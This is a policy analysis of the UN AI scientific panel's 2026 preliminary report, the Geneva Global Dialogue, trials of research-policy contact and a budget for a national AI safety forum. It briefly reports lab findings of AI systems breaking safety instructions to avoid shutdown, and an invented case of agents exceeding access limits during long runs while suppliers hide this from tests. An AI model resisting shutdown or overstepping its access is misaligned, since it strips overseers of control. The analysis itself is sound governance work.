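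Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat. His office works with two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The secretariat organises meetings and helps with drafting, but it does not direct the scientific work, and the panel does not need UN approval for its findings. Three people from the United Nations University helped write the first report and answered to the panel on its content. This arrangement is a sensible way to stop UN officials from gradually taking over the text.

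### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They met for three days in Madrid and more than 60 times online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it.

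The main findings included:

- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.
- In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months.
- Scientists cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
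- Governments, companies and other bodies use more than 40 types of instrument to govern AI, from laws to codes of ethics, but they rarely measure whether these work.
- AI performs badly in most of the world's languages. One translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

The panel also listed questions it could not answer confidently, including how far AI would help people start a pandemic deliberately and whether faster work on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive. For officials choosing between policies, the most serious gap is the lack of evidence about which policy instruments work. The panel plans separate short briefs on this subject, child safety and the environment.

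Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work, but the report came close to doing so in one place. The panel considered regular talks between developers, governments and scientists critical, found the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a platform at the UN "one promising option". Many governments would agree, but the UN had appointed the panel, and the American government had already objected to the UN's role in AI. Comparing several possible hosts would have been more neutral.

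### The Geneva meeting and what followed

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170 countries. The Dialogue reached far more governments than the network of AI safety institutes, but ministries had little time beforehand to study the report or ask specialists about it.

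In over 1,500 written submissions sent to the organisers before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building (investment in skills, computers and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported this split in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and noted that the major powers also approached the meeting differently. The European Union stressed the need for credible, independent science. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about economic growth and AI adoption.

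The co-chairs' summary repeatedly discussed human rights, the protection of children and the gap between rich and poor countries. Like the panel, it said that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. This does not show that the panel persuaded anyone, because developing countries had asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance in February, before the panel first met. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes the Dialogue mainly as a discussion of the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. Neither CADE nor Tanner and colleagues describe any joint response to the panel's warning about agents that break their instructions.

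On 23 July the Brookings and CEPS forum discussed the summer's meetings. Several participants were fairly positive about Geneva, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Some thought the panel's report had helped move the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva too abstract.

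China has offered governments another place to cooperate. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Developing countries that mainly want computers and training may prefer an organisation that promises both over a two-day discussion in Geneva or New York.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will come out in time for it. Before then, the co-chairs must consult governments to find "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after the May meeting. The Assembly can renew the mandate during a review in the session that opens in September 2027. If it does not, the panel could lose its main audience with well over a year of its members' terms left. Guterres, who has strongly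 supported both bodies, is due to leave office at the end of 2026.

### How the UN panel differs from the climate panel

Tony Oweke compared the panel with the IPCC in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, three weeks before the preliminary report appeared. Oweke is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He argued that such a panel has to satisfy governments, which want scientists to understand their priorities, without letting governments influence the results. Cash and colleagues made a similar point about salience, credibility and legitimacy.

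The IPCC handles this by giving governments and scientists separate jobs. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years. An international panel on biodiversity works similarly and takes about three years.

A seven-year cycle is too slow for AI policy. Scientists who started such an assessment of AI in 2019 would have planned it three years before ChatGPT existed and published it in 2026. The UN panel produces a report every year and can publish briefs in between. But Oweke argues that long cycles also leave time for extensive review, and he worries that the briefs will get less scrutiny than the annual reports. The preliminary report supports his concern, because the panel published it first and plans to consult outside experts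 more widely only now.

Governments also have much less control over the UN panel. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited way to guide its administration and more influence over who joined it, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution therefore created no assembly of governments to oversee the panel. It also omitted rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them. Bengio, Ressa and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules for conflicts of interest, evidence and disagreements while producing the reports.

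Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken findings they dislike. But a government that has approved a summary of climate science cannot easily claim later that scientists invented the findings. The UN panel gives up that advantage in return for speed and independence. This is the right choice for AI, as long as the panel shows outsiders how it reached its conclusions.

It has not yet done enough of this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, identified several problems:

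- The panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions.
- It published no declarations of its members' interests.
- It was supposed to record scientific disagreements, but presented a "broad consensus" and said only that members might not endorse every point.
- It criticised developers for testing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

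Tucker and colleagues did not claim that donors or companies had influenced the report. Nor are they hostile to the idea of a panel, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended one. They also questioned the secretariat's position within an office with its own policy goals. Oweke reported that governments had not wanted Gill's office to run the secretariat alone, because UN bodies compete for money and responsibilities. Yet in the July 2026 staff list, his office held every post in coordination, fundraising and communications.

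| Choice | AI summits and the International AI Safety Report | UN panel and Global Dialogue | Climate conferences and the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | A different country for each summit; Britain commissioned the report | UN General Assembly | UN bodies |
| Members | About 100 experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 experts for three years; all UN members may attend the Dialogue | Scientists write; member governments oversee |
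| Funding | Britain provides the secretariat | UN staff, three governments and a foundation | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments |
| Staff | UK AI Security Institute | Gill's office, with other UN bodies | A small secretariat and teams that support the writers |
| Confidentiality | Named contributors | Named members; no public record of their discussions | Governments approve summaries in closed sessions |
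| Output | A report before each recent summit, with updates | An annual report, with briefs | A full assessment every six to seven years, with special reports |
| Follow-up | Depends on the next host | Second Dialogue in May 2027; no meeting planned after it | Yearly conferences under a treaty |

### Company scientists on the UN panel

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, by Oweke's count. Governments disagreed about their own influence over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of these companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, partly because critics have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Even if panel members employed by these companies want to be impartial, they could worry about their chances of promotion.

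There is a good case for including AI company employees on the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that only a handful of organisations have trained the most advanced models, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess them. A panel made up entirely of academics would contain few people who had worked on such a model. People with that experience can tell colleagues that a published test is too easy, or that a safety technique which works on a small model becomes too expensive on a large one. Because the panel reviews public research, they can do this without revealing their employers' secrets.

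The four members who work for companies also cannot outvote the other 36, and their employers are publicly known. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grants or computers may have a similar conflict that is harder to see. Publishing every member's interests would solve this problem, but excluding company employees would not.

The panel could keep its company scientists but limit their influence. These scientists could comment on all the evidence, while other members draft and approve any passage about their employer's products or rules that would mainly affect their employer. Tucker and colleagues propose a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. The IPCC already has a committee that reviews confidential disclosures. The European Medicines Agency goes further and lets the public search its experts' declarations. Public declarations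 would suit this panel because it has warned about the power of a few companies.

### Do the two reports duplicate each other?

The UN argues that its panel fills a gap that no other body addresses, because it provides continuing assessments instead of "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The International AI Safety Report is also continuing, with two full editions and two updates since the start of 2025. Both projects review published research, avoid recommendations and aim to report about once a year. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, has contributed to both.

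The two reports also cover many of the same risks. Participants at the Brookings and CEPS forum noted that both discuss jobs, biological threats, cyberattacks, deepfake harassment and people's control over their own lives. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma, the most prominent idea in the panel's report.

The UN report covers more subjects, including farming, education, children and culture, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. The UN panel also has a wider mandate, since the General Assembly appointed its members and any UN member state can question them. A government that had no nominee on the British-run report's advisory panel may be more willing to trust the UN panel, which 117 countries approved.

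Keeping both also helps in case one ends, since Britain could stop paying for its secretariat or the Assembly could let the UN panel lapse. For now, the overlap mostly wastes the time of a small group of experts. The UN panel could reduce the overlap by taking the International AI Safety Report as its starting point on advanced models, noting only where its members disagree, and spending more time on subjects such as languages and public services. That would partly answer another complaint from Tucker and colleagues, who thought the panel had given too much space to extreme risks and too little to the harm AI already does.

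### Have governments used the reports?

The clearest uses of the International AI Safety Report are in other reports. Singapore's organisers used it to draft their research priorities, and the UN panel cited it. Both uses show that experts find the report useful, but neither is a government decision.

The International AI Safety Report may have indirectly strengthened the case for a California law, though the state might well have passed it anyway. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published a report on policy for advanced AI, which cited the International AI Safety Report on the main types of risk. That September, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which fitted the group's advice on transparency. But the group drew on many other sources, and the senator who wrote the law had been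 trying to regulate advanced AI since early 2024.

There is no documented case yet of a government changing a law or policy because of the UN panel's report, which is unsurprising so soon after a preliminary edition. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, a subject the panel had covered. But G7 leaders had already made commitments on AI and children in June, two weeks before the report came out.

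Governments could make the next report easier to use by asking the panel a precise question, as they did with the IPCC in 2015. The panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Before May 2027, governments could ask, for instance, which kinds of incident reporting have helped other industries prevent accidents, and what evidence there is that each would work for AI. They could then publish replies saying which findings they accepted and what they planned to do, so delegates at a later meeting could check whether they had done it.

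## Tests of whether contact with researchers changes policy

A trail of documents, like the one from the Paris climate conference to Britain's net zero law, can show that officials asked for research and then acted, but not what they would have done without the research. Experiments can test this by randomly choosing which officials get contact with researchers and comparing them with officials who don't. Researchers have run such experiments in the US Congress, Brazilian town halls and Australian health agencies. None dealt with AI or tested a complete standing forum, but each tested something that a forum does.

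### How rarely anyone checks

In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found 513 organisations in more than 40 countries that try to bring research and policy together. These organisations ran 1,923 initiatives, including networking events, fellowships, training courses and newsletters.

Only 57 of the organisations had published an evaluation. When Oliver and colleagues sorted the initiatives by type, counting some more than once, they found evaluations for 141 out of 2,321 entries, or 6 per cent. The share was slightly higher for professional partnerships and networks, the type closest to a standing forum, at 28 out of 286, or about 10 per cent. Most evaluations were annual or end-of-project summaries, often written by people who had worked on the project. Participants said they valued networking, especially when it continued for a long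 time. But Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an initiative had led decision-makers to use more evidence.

The search concentrated on Britain and ended in December 2020, shortly before the results from Congress and Brazil came out. Some organisations may also keep their evaluations private. The true share is therefore probably higher than 6 per cent, though it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Oliver and colleagues also thought untested initiatives could do harm. An official who spends an afternoon at a poor event has less time for a good one, and may turn away the next researcher who makes contact.

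An earlier review, *The Science of Using Science* (Langer, Tripney and Gough, 2016), reached a slightly more hopeful conclusion. It examined 36 systematic reviews of attempts to increase the use of research, then searched the wider social sciences for other ideas. It found reliable evidence that some approaches work. However, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, it listed more than 150 possible approaches, many with mixed evidence or none. Oliver and colleagues cited the review when they warned that sending out findings does little to remove the practical, cultural and institutional barriers that officials face.

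### Attitude, intention, use and policy

Evaluations are hard to compare because "impact" can mean at least four things:

- **Attitude:** an official values research more, or feels more confident about using it.
- **Intention:** she plans to use it.
- **Use:** she draws on it in her work. Conceptual use changes how she understands a problem, instrumental use shapes a particular decision, and tactical use helps her persuade others. She may also cite research only because a rule requires it.
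- **Policy:** her government adopts, changes or drops a measure.

An official can complete the first three stages without reaching the fourth. After a briefing on how to test AI models, a civil servant might value the research more, plan to consult it and quote it in a memo, but her minister might still reject the proposal. Even a new policy may not make anyone safer. A questionnaire at the end of a meeting can easily measure attitude and intention, but measuring policy requires going back a year or two later to see what the government did.

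### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The first randomised trial of this kind in the US Congress tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot, in which the programme's staff matched researchers with ten congressional offices and the offices made 79 requests for evidence. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which randomised 96 offices and 226 researchers separately.

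Programme staff first asked each office in the treatment group what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They trained researchers who knew those subjects, formed them into teams that could respond quickly, and arranged meetings with the offices. The researchers might then write a fact sheet, brief staff or comment on a draft bill. Offices in the control group received only research-based material that was already public. All the work concerned children and families.

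About six months later, the treatment offices valued research 7 per cent more as a way to understand issues. The two groups did not differ in how they valued it for making specific decisions or persuading others. The answers came from staff, mostly legislative assistants, and measure attitudes to research rather than how often anyone used it.

The bills are better evidence. In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of these contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues reported that 23 per cent more treatment offices than control offices introduced at least one such bill. The 23 per cent could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If the groups were the same size, a relative difference would mean about 72 per cent of treatment offices and 58 per cent of control offices, and a percentage-point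 difference would mean about 77 and 54 per cent. The groups had not differed before the trial.

A bill could qualify by citing a study or by calling for a new one, so the trial shows that contact changed what offices wrote, but not that their bills were better or that any became law. In Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, two of the trial's leaders noted that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to become law if they referred to scientific evidence. This correlation doesn't show that referring to evidence helps a bill pass, because legislators who are serious about passing a bill may also take more trouble over the evidence.

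The programme also helped researchers keep up their contact with policymakers. Among researchers in the trial's control group, who got ordinary training materials, contact declined over the months. An AI forum that wants busy scientists to keep coming may need to give them similar help.

Like a forum's secretariat, the programme's staff found out what officials needed, prepared the experts and followed up. But each office met its researchers separately, so officials from different offices did not hear each other's questions, and no company or campaign group was there to dispute the evidence.

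### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

The strongest evidence of a change in policy comes from a much smaller intervention. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains and represents mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend the confederation's 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained what earlier studies had found about the letters and gave the mayors a printed summary.

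The session was attended by 37.9 per cent of the mayors invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, the research team asked municipal officials whether their town was sending reminder letters, and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of towns. In the control group, 32 per cent of towns used the letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a town used them by ten percentage points, which implies a rise of about four points across all the mayors invited.

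The session had no effect on another common policy, financial incentives to pay taxes, so the mayors were probably responding to the information about letters and not just becoming more interested in collecting taxes. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the mayors needed the research or would have responded just as well to a plain recommendation from people they trusted.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 municipal officials responded to studies of early childhood programmes. The officials held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up about $36 worth of tickets to see a study's results. They changed their beliefs more when a study had a large sample, but did not care whether it came from a rich or a poor country. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

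Reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap, several trials had shown that they work, and a mayor can introduce them without opposition. A rule that makes AI companies delay a release has none of these advantages. The session was also very different from a standing forum, since the mayors heard one presentation and had no further meetings with researchers. The session does suggest that a forum should sometimes present one well-tested measure that its members have the power to adopt. The confederation probably also helped, because mayors already knew it and were attending its convention anyway.

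### A year of support for health agencies in Sydney

The Australian trial, known as SPIRIT, lasted longer and worked with whole organisations. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-year programme that gave six health policy agencies in Sydney 14 activities each. Leaders saw data on how their staff used research, and they set goals. Staff took part in workshops and three exchanges with researchers, and each agency could try out a service such as a rapid review of the evidence. A SPIRIT officer worked with a member of the agency's staff to adapt the programme.

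SPIRIT was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every agency eventually gets the programme and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Six agencies started in random order, two in each of three consecutive six-month periods. The design suited SPIRIT because the agencies were very different from each other, and each could be compared partly with its own earlier results.

Staff's confidence in using research rose by about 1.6 points on a scale from 7 to 35. Leaders reported better training and more ways to build relationships with researchers. But staff did not report more contact with researchers, and the trial found no overall increase in their use of research. Only tactical use clearly rose, with the odds about five times higher. The estimate for conceptual use was too uncertain to be useful, ranging from a halving of the odds to an elevenfold increase.

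Williamson and colleagues concluded that the trial had shown it was possible to increase the use of research. That is too generous, since little changed beyond confidence, systems and tactical use. They argued more convincingly that tactical use matters, because officials have to persuade senior colleagues and ministers, and a good study may help a sound proposal survive. In an AI forum, though, companies and campaigners may supply much of the evidence, so an official looking only for support could easily find some for either side.

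Like a standing forum, SPIRIT had monthly activities, permanent contact people and support from senior leaders. But it trained each agency's staff separately and did not create a group of officials and researchers who met throughout the year. Its results give organisers reason to doubt that contact will grow by itself after officials attend a few workshops.

### Dialogues on health policy

A deliberative dialogue has the format of a good forum meeting. A small group of officials, researchers and other interested people reads a summary of the evidence, then discusses a policy problem with a trained facilitator. *Evaluating deliberative dialogues focussed on healthy public policy* (Lavis, Boyko and Gauvin, 2014) studied three one-day dialogues on obesity in Canada, with 31 participants in all. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule and did not aim for consensus.

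The 29 people who answered the first questionnaire liked the dialogues. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the facilitators 6.1 and the Chatham House Rule 6.0. The nine policymakers were less satisfied than the others with who attended, and rated fair representation only 4.0. Intention to use this type of research averaged 5.8.

Six months later, only 14 people replied. Their written comments described 13 things they had done since, but only two involved applying evidence. Most of the others were about talking to more people or feeling better informed. Lavis and colleagues wrote that many participants had gone on to use the research, but two comments are weak evidence for that. They acknowledged that intention may be a poor substitute for behaviour. There was also no comparison group, and people who agree to spend a day discussing evidence may have intended to use it before they arrived.

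*Moving knowledge about family violence into public health policy and practice* (Boyko, Kothari and Wathen, 2016) evaluated a dialogue that was closer to a standing forum, because it was part of a meeting that a research network held every two years. The average intention was similar, at 5.5, and three people reported using the research.

These surveys are more useful for planning meetings than for proving influence, but even for planning, one country's results may not apply elsewhere. The Canadian policymakers rated the absence of a consensus the most useful feature, at 6.0, while participants in similar dialogues in six African countries considered it the least helpful.

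### What the results add up to

| Study | Contact with researchers | Attitude | Intention | Use of research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 96 offices | Help from matched researchers | 7% more value on research for understanding issues | No measure | More offices introduced bills with research language | No measure |
| Brazil, 1,818 mayors | One 45-minute session | Lasting change in beliefs about the letters | No measure | No separate measure | Adoption up 10 points among those who attended |
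| Sydney, six agencies | A year of workshops and exchanges | More confidence | No measure | More tactical use, no overall rise | No measure |
| Canada, 31 people | A one-day dialogue | Good ratings, no comparison group | 5.8 out of 7, no comparison group | A few reports after six months | No measure |

Contact with researchers can change what officials think and write, and sometimes what they do. The effects are modest, and the only measured policy change involved a cheap intervention backed by good evidence. The kind of use that increased differed between trials. Congressional staff came to value research more for understanding issues, while the Australians used it more for persuasion.

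The experiment with the group most like a standing forum took place outside national politics. It tested PROSPER, a programme that brought together people from schools, the police, parents' organisations and university advisory services to reduce drug use among young people. According to an account in Issues in Science and Technology by two researchers from the centre behind the congressional trial, the experiment involved over 400 community leaders and ran for about five years. Leaders in the programme were twice as likely as the control group to identify an evidence-based prevention programme, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. Later work also found less drug misuse among young people.

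This is encouraging for anyone who thinks mixed groups need years to produce results. But the PROSPER teams could choose a prevention programme that researchers had already tested, and then run it themselves. The UN's scientific panel found that governments rarely measure whether their AI policies work, so officials in an AI forum have no similar list of tested policies.

### Why a forum's effect is hard to isolate

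Officials who choose to join a forum differ from those who do not. In Brazil, younger mayors and those with a degree were more likely to accept the invitation. If Hjort and colleagues had compared mayors who came with mayors who stayed away, they might have credited the session with decisions that better-educated mayors would have made anyway. Members of an AI forum were likely interested in AI before they joined, so they would probably read more research than their colleagues even if the forum did nothing.

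Influence also takes time. The SPIRIT team developed a way to score the use of research in policy documents, but found that a document could take more than a year to write, so the trial was too short to show a reliable change. In AI, a serious incident or an election during that year could affect policy far more than any meeting. An official may also tell colleagues outside the forum what she learned, which makes members and non-members look more alike and hides part of the forum's effect.

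Confidentiality makes influence harder to trace. A researcher may recognise a forum's idea in a new regulation, but the Chatham House Rule stops members from confirming who raised it. The host knows more but has an interest in showing that the forum had influence, as with the Clinical Research Roundtable's claim about Medicare. Some evaluators in the experiments also had an interest in the results. Members of the team that tested the programme in Congress had helped to develop it, and the Sax Institute both ran SPIRIT and helped to evaluate it. Randomisation limits how far such interests can affect a result, and SPIRIT's statisticians did not know the agencies' identities.

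### A test that an AI forum could run

A new forum usually has more applicants than seats, so some have to wait. If 60 government offices want to join, the organisers could draw lots to admit 30 at once and the other 30 after 18 months. The waiting offices would still receive any urgent safety warnings and everything the forum published. An evaluator would compare the offices invited first with those invited later, including any that never attended, because dropping the absentees would reintroduce self-selection.

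A test with sixty offices can detect only a large effect. If 30 per cent of the waiting offices used one of the forum's findings, about 65 per cent of the first group would have to do so for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To detect a ten-point rise like the one in Brazil, organisers would need about 360 offices in each group, even if every invited office took part. One national forum can't recruit that many, but several forums could run the same test and combine their results.

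The organisers could also randomise the topics, which would avoid making any office wait. They would send members short evidence summaries on 20 topics, then choose ten by lot for discussion in the first year. If findings on those ten later appeared in members' work more often than findings on the other ten, discussion probably had an effect beyond that of the summaries. Topics that officials needed to discuss at once would have to be left out of the draw. Twenty topics is also a small sample, so the test would work better across several forums.

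Either test depends on tracing what officials did with the research:

1. Before each meeting, the secretariat records the findings that speakers will present. It picks specific ones, such as a test result or a definition of a serious incident, since "AI should be safe" could come from anywhere.
2. For at least two years, coders look for those findings in bills, guidance, consultation papers and questions at hearings. They do not know which offices had joined or which topics the forum had discussed.
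3. An interviewer asks the people who wrote some of the documents where their ideas came from. *How was research engaged with and used*, a study of 131 policy documents from the SPIRIT agencies, combined several methods to examine how their writers had used research.

Citation databases can help with the second step. Overton, for example, covers hundreds of thousands of policy documents from the US government and think tanks, along with the research they cite. But officials often use an idea without citing it, or cite a paper they have barely read, so the interviews are still necessary. The Chatham House Rule allows members to describe how they used a finding.

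Surveys should go to both groups of offices, before and after the first group joins. The organisers could take some of the questions from *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence* (2020), in which Long, Green and colleagues describe a questionnaire they gave to 80 congressional staff. It covered how much the staff used and valued research and how often they dealt with researchers.

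Someone other than the host should run the test, publish the plan before the first meeting and report the results even if they are disappointing. If members use findings they discussed no more often than findings they only received on paper, the organisers should change the meetings or hold fewer of them.

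## Designing and paying for a forum: a worked example

A forum has to pay its staff for a year or more before anyone can test whether it works. The example here is a national AI safety forum whose 40 members meet for two days, three times a year. Sixteen members are officials or legislative staff, 14 are researchers from universities and non-profits, six work for AI companies, and four come from organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks.

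### What one session costs

Few AI forums publish their budgets. One exception is *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a funding request from the non-profit AI Safety Asia. It sought $60,000 for a 55-minute session in New Delhi on how Asian governments could work together in an AI crisis. The money would also cover two or three private calls with interested governments and a short memo, due within ten working days. Staff and contractors would cost $30,000, activities $27,500 and overheads $2,500.

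These are planned costs, and some help was free. Senior officials were already coming to New Delhi for the summit, and partners such as AI Safety Connect may have contributed staff time. AI Safety Asia wanted another $40,000, mainly for staff time and travel, to add a reception, even though the Canadian High Commission was providing the venue.

A single fund, AISTOF, offered the full $100,000. Relying on one donor is a small risk for a one-day event, but a larger one for a standing forum, which still has salaries to pay the following year.

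### The annual budget

Every price in this table is an assumption for an expensive capital city, and organisers should replace it with a real quotation.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Salary, taxes and benefits | $190,000 |
| Technical writer | Salary, taxes and benefits | $140,000 |
| Policy liaison | Salary, taxes and benefits | $140,000 |
| Organiser | Salary, taxes and benefits | $90,000 |
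| Travel | 25 members at $1,200 each, three times | $90,000 |
| Venue and meals | $12,000 per meeting | $36,000 |
| Papers | Six at $5,000, each with two reviewers paid $500 | $36,000 |
| Outside evaluation | Fixed fee | $30,000 |
| Office and administration | $4,000 a month for rent and computing, plus $40,000 for accounts, insurance and legal advice | $88,000 |
| **Total** | | **$840,000** |

The travel figure allows $700 for a fare and $500 for two nights in a hotel. It assumes that nine members live nearby and that the companies pay for their own six employees. If the 25 travelling members had to fly between continents at $2,000 a fare, the forum would need another $97,500 a year.

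Travel, venue and meals cost $42,000 per meeting, compared with the $27,500 that AI Safety Asia budgeted for the activities around a much shorter session. Three sessions at AI Safety Asia's full price would cost $180,000, about a fifth of the forum's budget. Most of the difference pays for permanent staff, who account for two-thirds of the forum's budget. An error in the salary estimates would therefore change the budget most. If salaries were 20 per cent higher than budgeted, the forum would need another $112,000, whereas doubling the price of the venue and meals would add only $36,000.

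### What the staff do between meetings

The director raises money, settles the agenda with the members and deals with conflicts of interest. The technical writer reads new research, checks it with other specialists and explains it in a couple of pages. The writer needs enough training to recognise a badly designed test. The policy liaison keeps in touch with officials and knows which decisions they face and when. The organiser books travel and rooms, sends out papers and keeps the register of members' interests.

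If each of the four staff members works 220 days a year, the forum has 880 days of staff time. The three meetings take up 48 of those days, counting a day before and a day after each. The other 95 per cent of staff time costs about $530,000 a year, or more than 60 per cent of the budget.

An invented example shows how that time is spent. Suppose a university researcher finds that AI agents stay within their access limits during a standard 30-minute test but start to exceed them after several hours of work. She sends a draft to the forum in January. The technical writer asks a second laboratory to repeat the test on another model, then writes two pages on what happened and how far the result might apply to other systems.

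The liaison knows that a government purchasing department is drafting rules for buying AI agents and plans to make suppliers pass the 30-minute test. The official in charge asks how long the test should be and what a longer one would cost. The liaison takes these questions back to the researcher, who runs the agents for two, eight and 24 hours and finds that most failures appear in the first eight hours.

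Members discuss the result for 90 minutes at the March meeting. A company engineer warns that small suppliers cannot afford the longer test, while a hospital manager says her agents run all week. Within ten working days, the writer sends everyone a summary that includes the disagreement. In May the official puts an eight-hour test into the draft rules.

By autumn the first suppliers have taken the test, and the official notices that some of them cleared the agent's memory every hour, which hid the problem. The liaison tells the researcher, who could not have discovered this in her own laboratory, and she rewrites the test's instructions.

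This might take 12 days of the writer's time, eight of the liaison's, two of the director's and one of the organiser's, at a cost of about $15,000. The discussion in March costs about $5,000, if each meeting has 12 hours of sessions. The writer could handle perhaps ten findings a year this way and still have 100 days for meeting summaries and other work.

A forum could save $140,000 by hiring one person as both writer and liaison. But officials often want a clearer answer than the research supports, and the writer can refuse more easily when someone else has to keep the official happy.

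### If the largest funder leaves

Suppose one foundation pays 40 per cent of the budget, or $336,000 a year. The government pays 30 per cent, the six companies together pay 20 per cent, and smaller donors pay the rest. The forum also has $420,000 in reserves, enough to run for six months.

If the foundation leaves, the forum loses $28,000 a month, and its reserves cover the gap for 15 months. In general, the time covered is the months of reserves divided by the share of income lost, which here is six divided by 0.4. If the foundation had paid 80 per cent, the same reserves would last seven and a half months.

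Cancelling meetings would not help much. Each meeting costs $54,000, including its papers, so cancelling one would close only 16 per cent of the gap. Cancelling all three would close less than half of it, and the forum would no longer meet. Unless the director finds new money, she would eventually have to dismiss staff.

If finding a new funder takes a year, the forum needs $336,000 in reserve. If the foundation promised six months' notice, the forum would need only half that, and the promise would cost the foundation very little.

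A forum that saved $84,000 a year would need five years to build its reserves. The founders should therefore ask for that money at the start, which raises the funding they need for the first year to $1.26 million. Grants for a particular event can rarely be used for reserves, so at least one donor has to provide core funding.

### Capping company money

Many forums will want to cap the share of their income that comes from AI companies. The next table assumes that companies pay as much as the cap allows, that the foundation still gives $336,000, and that other donors make up the difference.

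| Cap on company money | Companies pay | Others pay | Annual income lost if the foundation leaves | Months the reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | $0 | $840,000 | $336,000 | 15 |
| 10% | $84,000 | $756,000 | $373,000 | 13.5 |
| 20% | $168,000 | $672,000 | $420,000 | 12 |
| One third | $280,000 | $560,000 | $504,000 | 10 |
| Half | $420,000 | $420,000 | $672,000 | 7.5 |

A higher cap makes the losses larger because the cap is a share of total income. If the foundation left, the other donors would still give $336,000, but a 20 per cent cap would let the forum accept only $84,000 from companies. It would have to turn down half of their usual contribution just when it needed the money. The Health Effects Institute has the same weakness.

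The forum could make a one-year exception and announce it publicly. Companies would supply a third of its income that year while the director looked for another foundation.

If the forum banned company money completely and the foundation replaced the companies' $168,000, the foundation would be paying 60 per cent of the budget. The forum would then depend more on one philanthropist's opinions, and its reserves would last only ten months if the foundation left. Capping company money at 20 per cent of the budget is a reasonable compromise, with each of the six companies paying the same $28,000 into a common pool.

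### Four choices about the rules

#### Company employees as members or only as witnesses

An engineer who works on a leading model can tell officials that a proposed rule rests on a mistake before they publish it. A witness answers questions once and leaves, but a member of the forum has to come back four months later and explain why something she said turned out to be wrong.

The objection is that members hear what officials are thinking before the officials have decided. Six large companies would have that access three times a year, while their smaller competitors and most of the public would not. Researchers might also hold back criticism in front of people who could later hire them or fund their work. Companies can supply the same technical facts as witnesses, without hearing the rest of the discussion.

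Membership is still the better choice for this forum, because so much of the evidence comes from companies. The forum itself should choose the six people for their technical work, and a company should not lose its seat if it stops paying. Company employees should leave the room when officials discuss enforcement or a decision that mainly affects their employer.

#### Closed or published discussion

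In a closed meeting, an official can admit that her department has no plan for a serious AI incident. If the forum published a transcript, she would probably read a prepared statement instead. But secrecy prevents outsiders from learning what the members know or from checking whether companies had too much influence.

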